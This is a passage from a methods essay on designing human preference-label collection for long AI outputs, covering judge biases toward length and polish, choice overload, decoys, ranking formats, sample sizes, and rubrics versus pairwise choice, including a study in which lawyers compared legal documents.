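The inconsistencies Ghafouri and colleagues found remained among people who passed attention checks, which suggests that carelessness doesn't fully explain them. The personal traits in the data did little to predict who would be inconsistent. In response to the objection that a better statistical model could account for the noise, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that labels with no preference behind them should be dropped, while labels that depend on wording call for a better question.

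None of this evidence concerns long outputs, but the argument probably applies even more strongly to them. A judge who has skimmed two forty-page reports may have no view on which is better overall, but will still have to choose one. Allowing ties doesn't fully solve this, because "equally good" and "I couldn't tell" are different answers. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, survey answers shift dramatically when people can say "I don't know". Those collecting preference data could cheaply offer that option and count how often judges use it.

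### Separating bias from taste

Length and polish can be part of quality, so preferring them isn't always an error. LMSYS points out that an answer that works through a problem step by step may be both longer and better. In the legal experiment by Yang and colleagues, the longer document was also the one designed to be better in 99.3% of pairs. Someone who has to present slides is right to care about their layout, and an adviser's confidence is useful when it is justified.

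A preference for longer outputs is an error only if judges would drop it once they knew more, and we can't tell from votes alone whether they would.

A better design makes two longer versions of the same report. One is padded, with repetition and filler that add no information. The other is just as long, but adds analysis that a specialist has confirmed is useful. Ordinary and informed judges then compare each version with the original. Suppose the results look like this (the numbers are invented):

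| Version compared with the original | Chosen by ordinary judges | Chosen by informed judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Padded | 60% | 35% |
| Extended with useful analysis | 62% | 75% |

Here ordinary judges like both long versions about equally, while informed judges like only the one with more substance. This difference shows that the ordinary judges are biased toward length, and a model trained on their labels would learn to pad. If 60% of informed judges had also chosen the padded report, the collector would have to accept that people prefer it or decide that the labels should follow some other standard.

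The same plan works for layout or tone. The collector prepares plain and polished versions of both an accurate report and a flawed one, to see whether polish makes people miss the flaw, as Hosking and colleagues' results suggest, or whether people simply like it. Someone has to check that the plain and polished versions of each report have the same content, because a model told to sound confident may also drop true caveats.

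Baig and colleagues recorded their researchers' discussions and used a model to classify the cause of each disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More careful reading, clearer writing or better information could fix these. In 21% of cases the researchers weighted or combined importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which is closer to taste. Another 23% came from different expectations about matters of fact, such as how well a technique would generalise. One of the researchers may turn out to be wrong about these, so they aren't matters of taste, but rereading the proposal wouldn't settle them.

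### How the predictions did

| Attribute | Result so far |
| --- | --- |
| Length | Longer answers usually win in chat. Whether judges give length more weight than they would if fully informed is still unclear. |
| Layout | Partly held. It has a small effect in chat votes once length is included, and a larger one on professional files, where some of it is deserved. |
| Tone | Held for short outputs. Positive answers win more votes, and crowd workers underestimate errors more when the writing is confident. |
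| Accuracy | Held for crowd workers and short outputs. Without planted errors, the expert studies can't show how many errors experts miss. |
| Omissions | Failed for items that the request names, which experts do notice. Untested for points that the judge would have to think of. |
| Stated uncertainty | Partly held. People rated cautious answers lower although they contained fewer factual errors, but nobody varied whether the caution was justified. |
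| Soundness of reasoning | Untested. None of these studies broke one step of an argument and left the conclusion alone. |
| Consistency across sections | Untested. Contradictions were rare in Hosking and colleagues' outputs, which were too short to put conflicting passages far apart. |

The prediction about consistency across sections would be one of the easier ones to test. A researcher could change one number in a long report so that it contradicts another, and vary how many pages separate the two.

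## Deciding how many outputs to show and how many judgments to collect

People collecting feedback can show a judge four or nine outputs at once instead of two and ask for a ranking, which yields more comparisons for each output the judge reads. One reason to hesitate is choice overload, the idea that people choose worse, or enjoy choosing less, when they have too many options.

The idea became famous through an experiment that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. They set up a tasting table in a Californian supermarket with either 24 or 6 jams. According to *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* (Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues, 2024), 60% of passers-by stopped when the table had 24 jams and 40% when it had 6. But only 3% of those who stopped bought jam when there were 24, compared with 30% when there were 6. That is about 2 buyers per 100 passers-by with 24 jams and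 12 with 6.

### The dispute over choice overload

Later experiments often failed to find choice overload. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 conditions from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The small sets averaged 7 options and the large sets 34. The average effect was 0.02 standard deviations in the direction of overload, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. One of the experiments repeated the jam study in a German supermarket with 504 people and found no overload.

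The results varied more than chance would explain, so real effects in opposite directions might cancel out in the average. People with expertise or clear preferences did better with larger sets. Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman argued in the same journal issue that we learn little from an overall average when the effect reverses from one condition to another.

Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2011) explained in their *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman* that they had originally left out the conditions in which people had prior preferences or were short of time, and had added them because the journal's reviewers, including one of the critics, asked them to. Leaving them out again gave an average effect of 0.04. Dropping their own experiments as well raised it to 0.14, but the confidence interval still included zero. They also pointed out that people had no strong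 preferences or expertise in 58 of the 63 conditions, so lacking a preference can't be enough to cause overload.

The critics then published their own meta-analysis. Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, used 99 observations from 7,202 people and found four conditions that make overload more likely:

- The task is difficult, for instance because time is short.
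- The options are hard to compare, or none is clearly best.
- People are unsure what they want.
- People want to choose with as little effort as possible.

Once the analysis took these conditions into account, the overall effect was significant. Both sides think that overload depends on the circumstances, but they disagree about whether anyone has identified those circumstances.

Zhang and Xu (2021) suggest in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens* that results conflict because satisfaction rises with the number of options up to a peak and then falls, and the peak comes earlier for some people and tasks than for others. An experiment comparing 6 options with 16 would find overload if the peak is at 6, and the opposite if it is at 16. Results should therefore disagree most when the two set sizes lie around the usual peak, whereas they should disagree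 least there if circumstances only made the curve steeper or flatter. Zhang and Xu found the most disagreement where the two set sizes averaged 10 to 12.

The pattern may partly reflect how researchers designed their experiments. For example, Chernev designed his 2003 studies to show the effect reversing, and two of them compared 4 chocolates with 16, an average of 10. Zhang and Xu report that leaving out one study at a time didn't change the pattern much, so experimental design probably isn't the whole explanation. Their method can't estimate how far the peak moves.

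Some experiments may also have missed overload. *A Better Test of Choice Overload* (2022) points out that when people have different tastes, fewer of them should walk away from a larger set, because more of them will find something they like. If equal numbers walk away from 6 jams and from 24, that may be a sign of overload.

### What carries over to judges

Most of these experiments measured whether people were satisfied or whether they chose anything at all. Someone paid to rank four reports can't skip the task, and may be unhappy with a ranking that is correct. So the research supports predicting only that judges ranking several long outputs will feel less sure of their answers than judges comparing two, and will choose "I can't tell" more often if the screen offers it.

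The prediction is more plausible for long outputs than for jam, because long outputs differ in many ways. Scheibehenne and colleagues list an experiment in which people made a hypothetical choice from 6 or 30 pencils. The larger set reduced satisfaction by 0.81 standard deviations when the pencils had six attributes, but didn't reduce it when they had one. An experiment with MP3 players that compared nine attributes with four gave a similar result. The samples were small, and the results don't show how many reports are too many. The peak around 10 to 12 comes mostly from consumer products, which people can take in far faster than a forty-page report.

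Asking judges to explain their choices may make large sets even harder to judge. Misuraca and colleagues report that people who have to justify a choice prefer smaller sets and more often put off choosing from large ones. Many people who collect preference judgments ask for a written reason, and it is hard to explain why one report ranks third out of nine.

Besedes, Deck and colleagues (2015) measured the quality of decisions, which is closer to what a collector needs. In *Reducing Choice Overload without Reducing Choices*, they kept the full set of options but had people work through it in stages. People made better decisions in a tournament, where they chose within small groups and then among the winners. Comparing each new group with the favourite so far did not help, because people tended to stick with the favourite. A collector who wants the best of nine reports should therefore avoid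 showing the current favourite alongside each new group of reports.

### How a third output can change the choice between two

Adding even a third output can change how judges choose between the first two. Suppose that 40 of 100 judges prefer Report A from the earlier example and 60 prefer Report B. The collector then adds Report C, which resembles A but scores one point lower on every attribute. Hardly anyone should choose C, and its presence shouldn't affect the choice between A and B. But C makes A look good, because A beats it on everything, while B still loses to C on completeness, clarity and layout. With all three shown, perhaps 48 judges choose A, 50 choose B and 2 choose C.

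This is a decoy effect, and C is the decoy. The effect violates economists' regularity axiom, which states that adding an option can't raise the share of people who choose one of the others. It also violates the extension of the Bradley-Terry model to three or more options, which assumes that the odds between A and B don't depend on which other options the judge sees. In this invented example, B's lead over A falls from 0.41 to 0.04, even though neither report changed.

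Decoys could easily turn up in preference data, because collectors often draw several outputs from the same model, and one may be a slightly worse version of another. It is hard to say how much they matter for long reports. The effect requires the judge to notice that A is better than C in every respect, which is easy in a table of scores and much harder after reading three reports. Hayes, Holmes and Trueblood traced the mixed results partly to the format of the values, which is consistent with this.

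A similar output can also take first places away from A. If C is about as good as A, the judges who like that kind of report will split their first-place votes between the two, which can leave B with the most. A full ranking avoids this because it records whether each judge put A above B, but it doesn't remove the decoy effect, which changes how judges order A and B.

### Pairs, ranked lists and best-worst choices

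To train its 2022 model InstructGPT, OpenAI had judges rank four to nine outputs for each prompt, then converted each ranking into pairs. A ranking of *K* outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four outputs give 6 pairs and nine give 36.

In a best-worst choice, the rater picks only the best and worst outputs in a set. With four outputs, these picks determine the order of every pair except the middle two.

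The table compares these tasks for 5,000-word reports and gives the information in each answer in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The figures are upper limits, reached only if every possible answer is equally likely and judges make no mistakes.

| Task | Pairs settled | Information | Time to read everything once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
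| Choose from a pair | 1 of 1 | 1 bit | 42 minutes |
| Best and worst of four | 5 of 6 | 3.6 bits | 84 minutes |
| Rank four | 6 of 6 | 4.6 bits | 84 minutes |
| Best and worst of nine | 15 of 36 | 6.2 bits | 189 minutes |
| Rank nine | 36 of 36 | 18.5 bits | 189 minutes |

Ranking reports in a list saves only reading time. Four reports take 84 minutes to read whether a judge ranks them together or compares them as two separate pairs, but the ranking settles six comparisons and the pairs settle only two. To produce that ranking by comparing reports two at a time, the judge may need five comparisons, and ranking nine reports takes at least 19 in the worst case. Judges who skip that work are probably ordering the reports by whatever they remember of each.

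Mistakes also spread further in a list. If a judge misses an invented figure and ranks the worst of four reports first, three of the six pairs are wrong. In InstructGPT's data, the pairs from one ranking were so closely related that shuffling them in with the rest made the reward model overfit. OpenAI therefore kept all the pairs from a prompt together in training. Thirty-six pairs from one tired judge are far less useful than 36 pairs from different people.

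Rankings also leave no way to record circular choices, so the collector loses a useful warning sign.

Showing two outputs at a time seems the safer default for long reports. Asking judges to pick the best and worst of three or four outputs is worth trying when each output is short enough to remember. Judges then don't have to rank the middle outputs, which are likely to differ least. A pilot can help decide between the formats by giving similar judges the same outputs in both and counting how many correctly ordered pairs each format produces per hour.

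### Time per pair and fatigue

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* contains unusually detailed rules for comparing research reports. Judges first write down the request's requirements. They then read each report in full without comparing them, go through both again side by side, and choose. The guidelines suggest an average of 10 to 15 minutes per pair, and the project flags and re-collects any judgment made in less than three minutes. In the legal study by Yang and colleagues, the median time was 1.92 minutes, so more than half of the judgments would have been flagged, though legal documents can be much shorter than research reports.

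At 238 words a minute, a person can read about 3,600 words in 15 minutes. That is enough to read two 1,800-word reports once, with no time left to reread them. Two 5,000-word reports would take almost three times as long. A collector should therefore base both the expected time and the minimum time on the length of the outputs.

The same project limits each judge to 30 pairs a day and four hours without a break. These limits are generous, since 30 pairs at the suggested pace take between 5 and 7.5 hours, a full day of close reading. The limits are rules rather than findings, because the project doesn't report how accuracy changed over a day.

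Other evidence on fatigue is limited. Pachur's second experiment added breaks and extra practice together, so it can't separate their effects, and Spinks and Mortimer's participants made only eight choices each.

Collectors can measure fatigue by placing pairs with known answers at random points in the day. The research-report project already includes these "gold" pairs as 5% of each batch. A judge doing 30 pairs a day would see only one or two, too few to show whether that judge gets worse during the day. Sixteen judges would see about 480 in a month, which is enough to compare mornings with afternoons. The gold pairs should be new to the judges, but this project takes them from the set used in training.

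Time per pair largely determines the budget. The project collected preferences on more than 5,000 pairs, with at least three judges for each. At the suggested pace, those judgments would take between 2,500 and 3,750 hours.

### How many judgments it takes to detect a difference

Collectors often want to know which of two models is better overall. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, works out how many judgments that takes. The answer depends on the margin δ, which is how far the better model's true win rate lies above 50%, leaving out ties:

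n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

The constant comes from two common choices, a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a difference when the models are equally good and a 90% chance of detecting a difference when they differ by δ.

Suppose the better model wins 56% of comparisons. Its margin over 50% is 0.06, so the study needs 2.63 / 0.06² ≈ 731 judgments. With that many judgments, the observed win rate typically misses the true one by about 1.85 percentage points, so a result above 53.6% is too high to attribute to chance. If the true rate is 56%, about 90% of studies this size will get a result above 53.6%.

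| True win rate | Judgments needed | Hours at 12.5 minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 66 | 14 |
| 60% | 263 | 55 |
| 56% | 731 | 152 |
| 55% | 1,051 | 219 |
| 52% | about 6,570 | about 1,370 |

Halving the margin between two models quadruples the number of judgments needed to detect it. Small margins are fairly common. Of 34 pairs of models with at least 200 votes each on Chatbot Arena, Lee found six with win rates within 10 points of even. The typical margin among those six would take about 500 judgments to detect. A study that finds no significant difference after 200 judgments is therefore weak evidence that the models are equal, and Lee argues that researchers should call it underpowered instead of concluding that they are.

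Lee recommends estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments, but this is risky. If 28 of 50 pilot judgments favour one model, the observed win rate is 56%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%. For that range, the formula would give anything from 66 judgments to an unlimited number. It seems better to choose in advance the smallest difference that would change a decision, and plan to collect enough judgments to detect it.

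Choosing prompts carefully may help, but the evidence is mixed. Lee finds that results vary about 1.5 times less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench, which has a fixed set of prompts, than on Arena, and argues that this makes differences easier to detect. But the median margin in the same paper is smaller on MT-Bench (28.5 points) than on Arena (32.1 points). Lee also proves that when a model's advantage is spread across many types of prompt, no way of allocating judgments does much better than following the natural mix of prompts.

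### When errors don't average out

The formula assumes that judgments are independent, in which case random mistakes increase the number of judgments needed but don't change which model wins. Suppose careful judges would favour one model 60% of the time, but one judgment in five is reversed at random. The win rate falls to 56%, and the number of judgments needed rises from 263 to 731. If doubling the time per pair halved the error rate, 411 judgments would be enough, but they would take 171 hours, compared with 152 hours for the 731 faster ones. Slower judging may therefore not save time when errors are purely random.

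Judgments from the same person usually aren't independent. If 10 judges make 73 judgments each, and judgments from the same judge have a correlation of 0.05, the 730 judgments carry about as much information as 159 independent ones. Spreading them over 73 judges with 10 judgments each raises that to about 503.

A correlation shared by all the judgments is a bigger problem, because it limits how much collecting more of them can help. If every two judgments have a correlation of ρ, no number of them can give more information than 1/ρ independent judgments. At ρ = 0.001 that limit is 1,000, and detecting a 55% win rate reliably takes 1,051 independent judgments, so no study could do it. Lee checked the Arena votes for correlation within prompts and found almost none, but few prompts there appear more than once.

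That check also can't detect a preference that judges carry from one prompt to the next. Suppose informed judges would favour model A 56% of the time, but ordinary judges favour model B 54% of the time because it writes longer reports. The votes could still look independent. With about 1,640 votes, the study would have a 90% chance of finding a statistically significant advantage for B, and with 5,000 it would almost certainly find one.

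## Deciding whether to judge the whole output or its parts

Collecting more votes doesn't correct a mistake that most judges make, so the people collecting feedback may have to change the task they give judges. One option is decomposition, in which judges score qualities such as accuracy, reasoning and clarity separately, and a formula or a person combines the scores. Many teams do this with a rubric, a written list of criteria with a separate score for each. The alternative is a whole judgment, one overall verdict on an output or a pair of outputs.

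Splitting a judgment into separate scores could help in two ways. Random errors in the scores may partly cancel out, and a form with a box for accuracy makes raters less likely to forget it. The reduction in random error is easy to calculate and often smaller than people expect.

### How much random error splitting removes

Suppose a judge gives an output *k* part-scores and averages them. Each score has an error with variance s² (the average squared error), and the errors have a correlation of *r* with one another. The error in the average then has a variance of

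s²[(1 − r)/k + r]

If the errors are unrelated, five parts leave 0.20 of the original variance. If the correlation between errors, *r*, is 0.6, five parts leave 0.68. Twenty parts would still leave 0.62, and no number of parts can bring the share below 0.60.

A likely source of this correlation is the halo effect, in which a person's overall impression affects their ratings of separate qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of a man's intelligence, physique, leadership and character correlated more closely than seemed plausible. Yang and colleagues cite research on writing assessment that found the same problem in rubric scores. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, the halo effect may also explain why crowd workers marked off-topic outputs as less factual.

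When the parts have unequal weights, the sum of the squared weights replaces 1/k in the formula. For Reports A and B from the earlier example, that sum is 0.23, so their six parts reduce random error about as much as four or five equally weighted ones. B's true score is 1.35 points higher than A's. The table below shows how often a team would choose B if every score, whether for a part or the whole, had a typical error of 2 points out of 10.

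| How the team judges the pair | Chance of choosing B |
| --- | --- |
| One whole judgment of each report | 68% |
| Six part-scores from one judge, r = 0.6 | 72% |
| Six part-scores from six judges, r = 0.1 | 81% |
| Six part-scores with unrelated errors | 84% |
| Average of six whole judgments from different judges | 88% |

In the last row, six people who each judge the whole report do slightly better than six people who each judge one part, because the weighted total depends heavily on the accuracy score. Splitting the report is better than adding people only if the parts are easier to judge. In this example, the typical error in a part-score would have to be at least 15% smaller than in a whole judgment, even with no halo effect.

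The better argument for splitting the judgment into parts is that evaluators can make the same errors. If they all judge whole outputs by completeness, clarity and layout, they will favour the output that does best on those, even if it is less accurate. Adding more evaluators who judge the same way won't help, but having one person check accuracy could change the result.

But a judge can fill in a score for each criterion without checking each one. Suppose a judge scores completeness, clarity and layout properly, then fills in the other three boxes with the average of those scores. Report A gets 8.3 for accuracy, reasoning and stated uncertainty, and B gets 5.7. The weighted total now favours A by 8.28 to 5.72, which is wrong by a wide margin even though the judge filled in every box and the formula used the right weights.

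### Tests with known answers

Some of the clearest tests of decomposition involved estimating quantities. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) randomly divided 151 students into two groups. One group directly answered questions such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. The other estimated parts of the problem, such as the population, the average family size and the share of families with a camera, and the researchers calculated the answer from these estimates.

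They measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true answer by the smaller. A ratio of 5 therefore means that the estimate was five times too high or five times too low. These are the median ratios for one set of 50 students:

| Quantity | Direct estimate | Calculated from parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US families | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| High-school dropouts | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Packs of Polaroid film | 10.2 | 7.0 |
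| Pounds of tobacco | 18.0 | 7.4 |
| Postcards sent to a radio contest | 831.3 | 147.8 |

Across all the classes, splitting gave a significantly better result in nine of 13 comparisons and a worse result in only one. It helped most on the questions students knew least about. Offering prizes for accuracy made no clear difference.

The researchers had chosen parts that people were likely to know something about. In a side test, 11 students who split two of the questions their own way did worse than 11 who received a ready-made split, though the difference could be due to chance.

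Later results were less favourable. In MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, 280 people made 1,078 estimates on ten problems. Splitting reduced error on five of the six problems with very large, uncertain answers. It increased error on three of the four problems with small answers:

| Quantity | Direct estimate | Calculated from parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US car accidents a year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
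| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide a year | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| US bank failures in 1993 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US a year | 4.9 | 46.8 |

For the question about immigrants, people's guesses about the parts varied as much as their guesses about the total, so splitting the question didn't help. Multiplying the parts also compounded the errors. If two numbers are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

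MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that splitting a question works best when the question is hard, its parts are easier, and the errors in the parts don't all go in the same direction. The third condition should matter less for rubrics that add up scores, since *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* describes multiplied estimates as especially sensitive to correlated errors. The second condition applies directly. "Does the cited source contain this figure?" is much easier to answer than "How good is this report?", but "How sound is the reasoning?" may be almost as hard.

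### Tests of evaluations and choices

In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) worked out when splitting a probability estimate into parts makes it more consistent. They derived a formula for the random error in a combined estimate from the properties of its components, and compared that error with the error in a direct estimate.

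The benefit of judging parts separately depends on the parts. Suppose a judge estimates the chance that a report's forecast will prove right by considering two scenarios separately. If the scenarios are equally likely and the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, combining the estimates halves the error variance. If one scenario has a 90% chance, 82% of the variance remains, because the combined estimate depends mostly on the estimate for that scenario. Any error in the 90% figure would add to the variance.

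Ravinder and Kleinmuntz (1991) extended the analysis to sums of attribute scores in *Random Error in Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility*. Ravinder then tested the idea in *Random error in holistic evaluations and additive decompositions* (1992) by having people make the same evaluations twice. In both groups of participants, scores combined from the parts had significantly less random error than evaluations of the whole. The number of attributes made no significant difference.

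For someone collecting preference labels, the order of the options matters more than their exact scores. Cho (1992), in *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation*, asked people to evaluate six imaginary jobs in four ways, from a single overall score to scores on 12 narrow attributes, and to repeat the evaluations two weeks later. With more attributes, each job's score changed less between sessions, though each further split helped less than the one before. But the correlation between the two sessions' scores didn't improve significantly, so people may have been no more consistent about which jobs were better. Averaging many scores tends to pull the overall scores closer together, which could make them look more stable without making the order more reliable.

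These studies measured whether people repeated their own answers, so a judge who ignores accuracy every time could do very well on them. Cho also reports an objection by Pitz, Heerboth and Sachs (1980) that people may judge the parts by the same flawed methods they use to judge the whole.

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, found that careful analysis can make preferences worse. In their first experiment, 49 students rated strawberry jams. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked the jams agreed less with experts' ratings than students who didn't. In a teaching version of the experiment described by Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, the comparison group writes about their choice of college subject instead, so both groups write before rating the jams.

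In the second experiment, which is closer to using a rubric, 243 students chose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons, while others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons drew attention to poor criteria, while rating many attributes made the courses seem more alike.

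Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) argue that people often form satisfactory preferences when left alone, and that thinking about reasons can disturb them. This seems more plausible for jam than for a research report, because tasting jam provides most of the information a person needs, while someone judging a report has to look up some of it elsewhere. The findings still support collecting a judge's written explanation after the label, because a judge who has to write the explanation first may choose whichever output is easier to defend.

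### Putting the part-scores back together

A team with good scores for each part still has to combine them. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that the exact weights often matter little. In a 1974 paper with Bernard Corrigan, and again in 1979, he showed that a weighted sum, even one with equal weights, could predict outcomes such as students' grades better than human judges could.

Dawes and Corrigan, as summarised by Cho, explain that simple sums work when more of each attribute is consistently better or worse, the scores contain some error, and departures from the ideal weights make little practical difference. The last condition is doubtful for outputs with different strengths. In the example, equal weights still favour Report B, but only by 39 points to 38.

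The story comparisons in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* show what can go wrong. Seven readers compared stories by two DeepSeek models, R1 and V3, on five qualities and also gave an overall preference. There were 20 pairs, so each row comes from 140 judgments:

| Question | Chose the R1 story |
| --- | --- |
| Which provokes more emotion? | 61.4% |
| Which has more narrative complexity? | 58.6% |
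| Which shows more empathy? | 52.9% |
| Which is more authentic? | 47.9% |
| Which is more engaging? | 39.3% |
| Average of the five | 52.0% |
| Which do you prefer overall? | 42.9% |

R1 beat V3 on three of the five qualities and led slightly on average, but readers tended to prefer V3's stories overall. They may have cared more about engagement than about the other qualities, or about something the list left out. The margins of error are wide enough that the overall preference could be an even split. Even so, adding up the scores for each quality would have produced labels that many readers disagreed with.

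Research on hiring and university admissions is stronger evidence for using a formula. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Nathan Kuncel and colleagues compared formulas with experts who combined the same kinds of information, such as test scores and interview ratings, into an overall impression. For job performance, the formulas' predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with the outcome, compared with 0.28 for the experts' predictions. The experts were less accurate than the formulas even when they knew the job and the organisation well.

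Employers can check their formula against how well the people they hire eventually do the job. A team judging research reports rarely has such a result to check against. It can estimate weights from the choices of informed judges, as in the pilot described earlier, but the formula will reproduce whatever those judges value. A formula also misses any problem that its criteria don't cover, such as when a well-written report answers the wrong question.

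Some rubrics require an output to pass every check instead of adding up the scores. This suits serious faults, because good layout can't make up for an invented figure. But it also means that judges' small mistakes do more harm. If a report deserves to pass ten checks and the judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing each one, the report will fail about 40% of the time. Such requirements are probably best kept for a few faults that judges can verify.

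### Scoring two reports with the mediating assessments protocol

In 2019, Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed a compromise called the mediating assessments protocol. They designed it for large business decisions, such as whether to buy a company. People assess the important aspects separately and hold back their overall opinion until they have finished. They then judge the whole with all the assessments in front of them.

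For Reports A and B, the protocol could work like this:

1. **List the assessments.** Before anyone opens the reports, the team agrees to assess accuracy, reasoning, completeness, stated uncertainty, clarity and layout. It also decides what evidence each score needs. For accuracy, this might mean checking ten important claims in each report against their sources.
2. **Set a common scale.** The team agrees what the numbers mean by comparing them with reports it has already judged. An 8 for accuracy might mean "more accurate than four out of five earlier reports".
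3. **Assess the parts separately.** One judge checks accuracy and gives A a 4 and B an 8. Other judges, who can't see those scores, assess the remaining attributes and give the scores in the earlier table.
4. **Look at the scores together.** A further judge sees all 12 scores and the evidence for them. This judge can see that A's advantages are mostly in presentation, while B's are in accuracy and honesty about uncertainty.
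5. **Make the whole judgment.** The judge chooses B. The weighted totals, 7.00 for B and 5.65 for A, provide a check. A judge who still preferred A would have to write down what the scores had missed.

The last step adds a weighted total to the protocol, which leaves the final decision to informed intuition. Given Kuncel and colleagues' results, a team should be wary of letting judges freely overrule the formula. It could record both the formula's choice and the judge's, then check which agrees more often with informed judges on a set of test pairs.

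Using separate judges is expensive, but it addresses the halo effect because the person checking claims against sources doesn't need to form a view about the layout. A team that can't afford six people could have one judge do the quick assessments and another check accuracy and reasoning.

The protocol draws mainly on research into structured job interviews, in which interviewers score several qualities separately before giving an overall rating. This research is reasonable support for the general approach, but it may not apply as well to reports. An interviewer can assess most qualities during one conversation, while checking a single claim in a report may take half an hour.

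### Lawyers try both methods

Yang and colleagues, whose pairwise results appeared earlier, made the most direct comparison of rubrics and pairwise choice on long professional documents. They had 51 lawyers evaluate documents for 30 legal tasks, using a rubric for some tasks and pairwise choice for others.

To create differences in quality, the researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to write at an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level on six dimensions: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. They generated 50 documents at each level for each task. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience thought the variation resembled what a senior lawyer might see in junior colleagues' work.

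Each lawyer received the tasks in random order and alternated between the methods. When using a rubric, they scored one document at each level, and when using pairwise choice, they compared all three possible pairs. Legal experts had written the rubrics, which ranged from 2 criteria for a question about a filing form to 26 for an email advising a client. Some criteria added points, and others deducted them for faults such as invented material.

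| | Pairwise choice | Rubric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual judgments that favoured the intended better document | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Tasks where pooled judgments put "excellent" above "intermediate" | 97% | 57% |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A rubric evaluation covers only one document, so scoring both documents in a pair takes two evaluations, or about 9.5 minutes. This is roughly five times as long as choosing between them.

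The rubrics seem to have done badly because most of their criteria didn't separate the quality levels. When Yang and colleagues compared how documents of different quality scored on the same criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. A document can mention every required clause and still analyse them poorly. The penalties don't seem to be the cause, since removing them hardly changed the human results, and the scores weren't bunched at the top of the scale.

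Several lawyers scored a few of the documents with the same rubric, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.442 where 1 is perfect. So a rubric can help people agree without helping them find the better document, and hiring more people to apply it won't fix criteria that miss what matters.

Pairwise choice also did better when the researchers used GPT-5.4 as a judge. GPT-5.4 favoured the document intended to be better 59.9% of the time in pairwise choice and 42.7% of the time with rubrics, which is worse than guessing. The penalties did matter for GPT-5.4, because they cancelled out the extra points that better documents earned.

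### Was it quality or length?

The follow-up by Yang and colleagues reversed which document in a pair was longer. For example, if the excellent document had been 400 words longer than the weaker one, the weaker one was replaced with a version meant to be 400 words longer than the excellent one. Twelve of the original lawyers judged the 300 new pairs.

They had chosen the excellent document in 70.3% of the original pairs. After the change, they chose it in only 43.7%. To separate length from everything else, the researchers assumed that being longer had helped the excellent document exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it:

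- Before the change: 50 + Q + L = 70.3
- After the change: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

*L* is the part of the advantage associated with length and *Q* is the rest, both in percentage points. Solving the two equations gives *L* = 13.3 and *Q* = 7.0. Dividing 13.3 by the original 20.3-point advantage over guessing gives the 66% mentioned earlier. If the documents had been equally long, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent one about 57% of the time.

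That 57% for pairwise choice isn't directly comparable with the rubrics' 54.2%, because it comes from a smaller set of pairs and the lawyers didn't score the new documents with rubrics. Longer documents may also have earned more rubric points. We therefore don't know which method would do better if length were unrelated to quality.

The 66% estimate is also uncertain, and the share associated with length could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 94%. Length can also be part of quality. But a model given only surface features, such as word count, sentence length and headings, predicted the lawyers' original choices moderately well, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

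Yang and colleagues point out other limits. They meant their excellent documents to be better on all six dimensions at once, which makes it easier to judge a document as a whole. Real documents may be thorough but unclear, or precise but shallow. The rubrics came from an existing benchmark and may not have matched the qualities the researchers varied, so better rubrics might have performed much better.

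The study also wasn't designed to test which method catches hidden factual errors, such as a false date in an otherwise excellent memo. A rubric that required the lawyer to check that date might have worked far better than a two-minute comparison.

### What rubrics can still offer

Unlike a pairwise label, which records only which document was preferred, a rubric also records why, so a team can see that a model is losing points on citations and fix that. Yang and colleagues suggest using rubrics to guide pairwise choices rather than to replace them.

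Rubrics can also work well as training signals. Yang and colleagues describe earlier research in which models trained with rubrics followed instructions better than those trained with preference-based reward models. In medicine and science, rubric training beat training on overall ratings by a model judge. These results don't show which method is best for legal memos or market reports, where experts may disagree about what makes a good answer.

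*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* tries to combine the methods by learning rubrics from pairwise choices. The researchers trained a model to write a separate rubric for each request. A model judge then scored two reports on every criterion, and the rubric writer earned a reward if the weighted total favoured the report that experts had preferred. On new requests, the different methods matched the experts' majority choice at these rates:

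| Method | Match with experts |
| --- | --- |
| One general rubric for every request | 48.8% |
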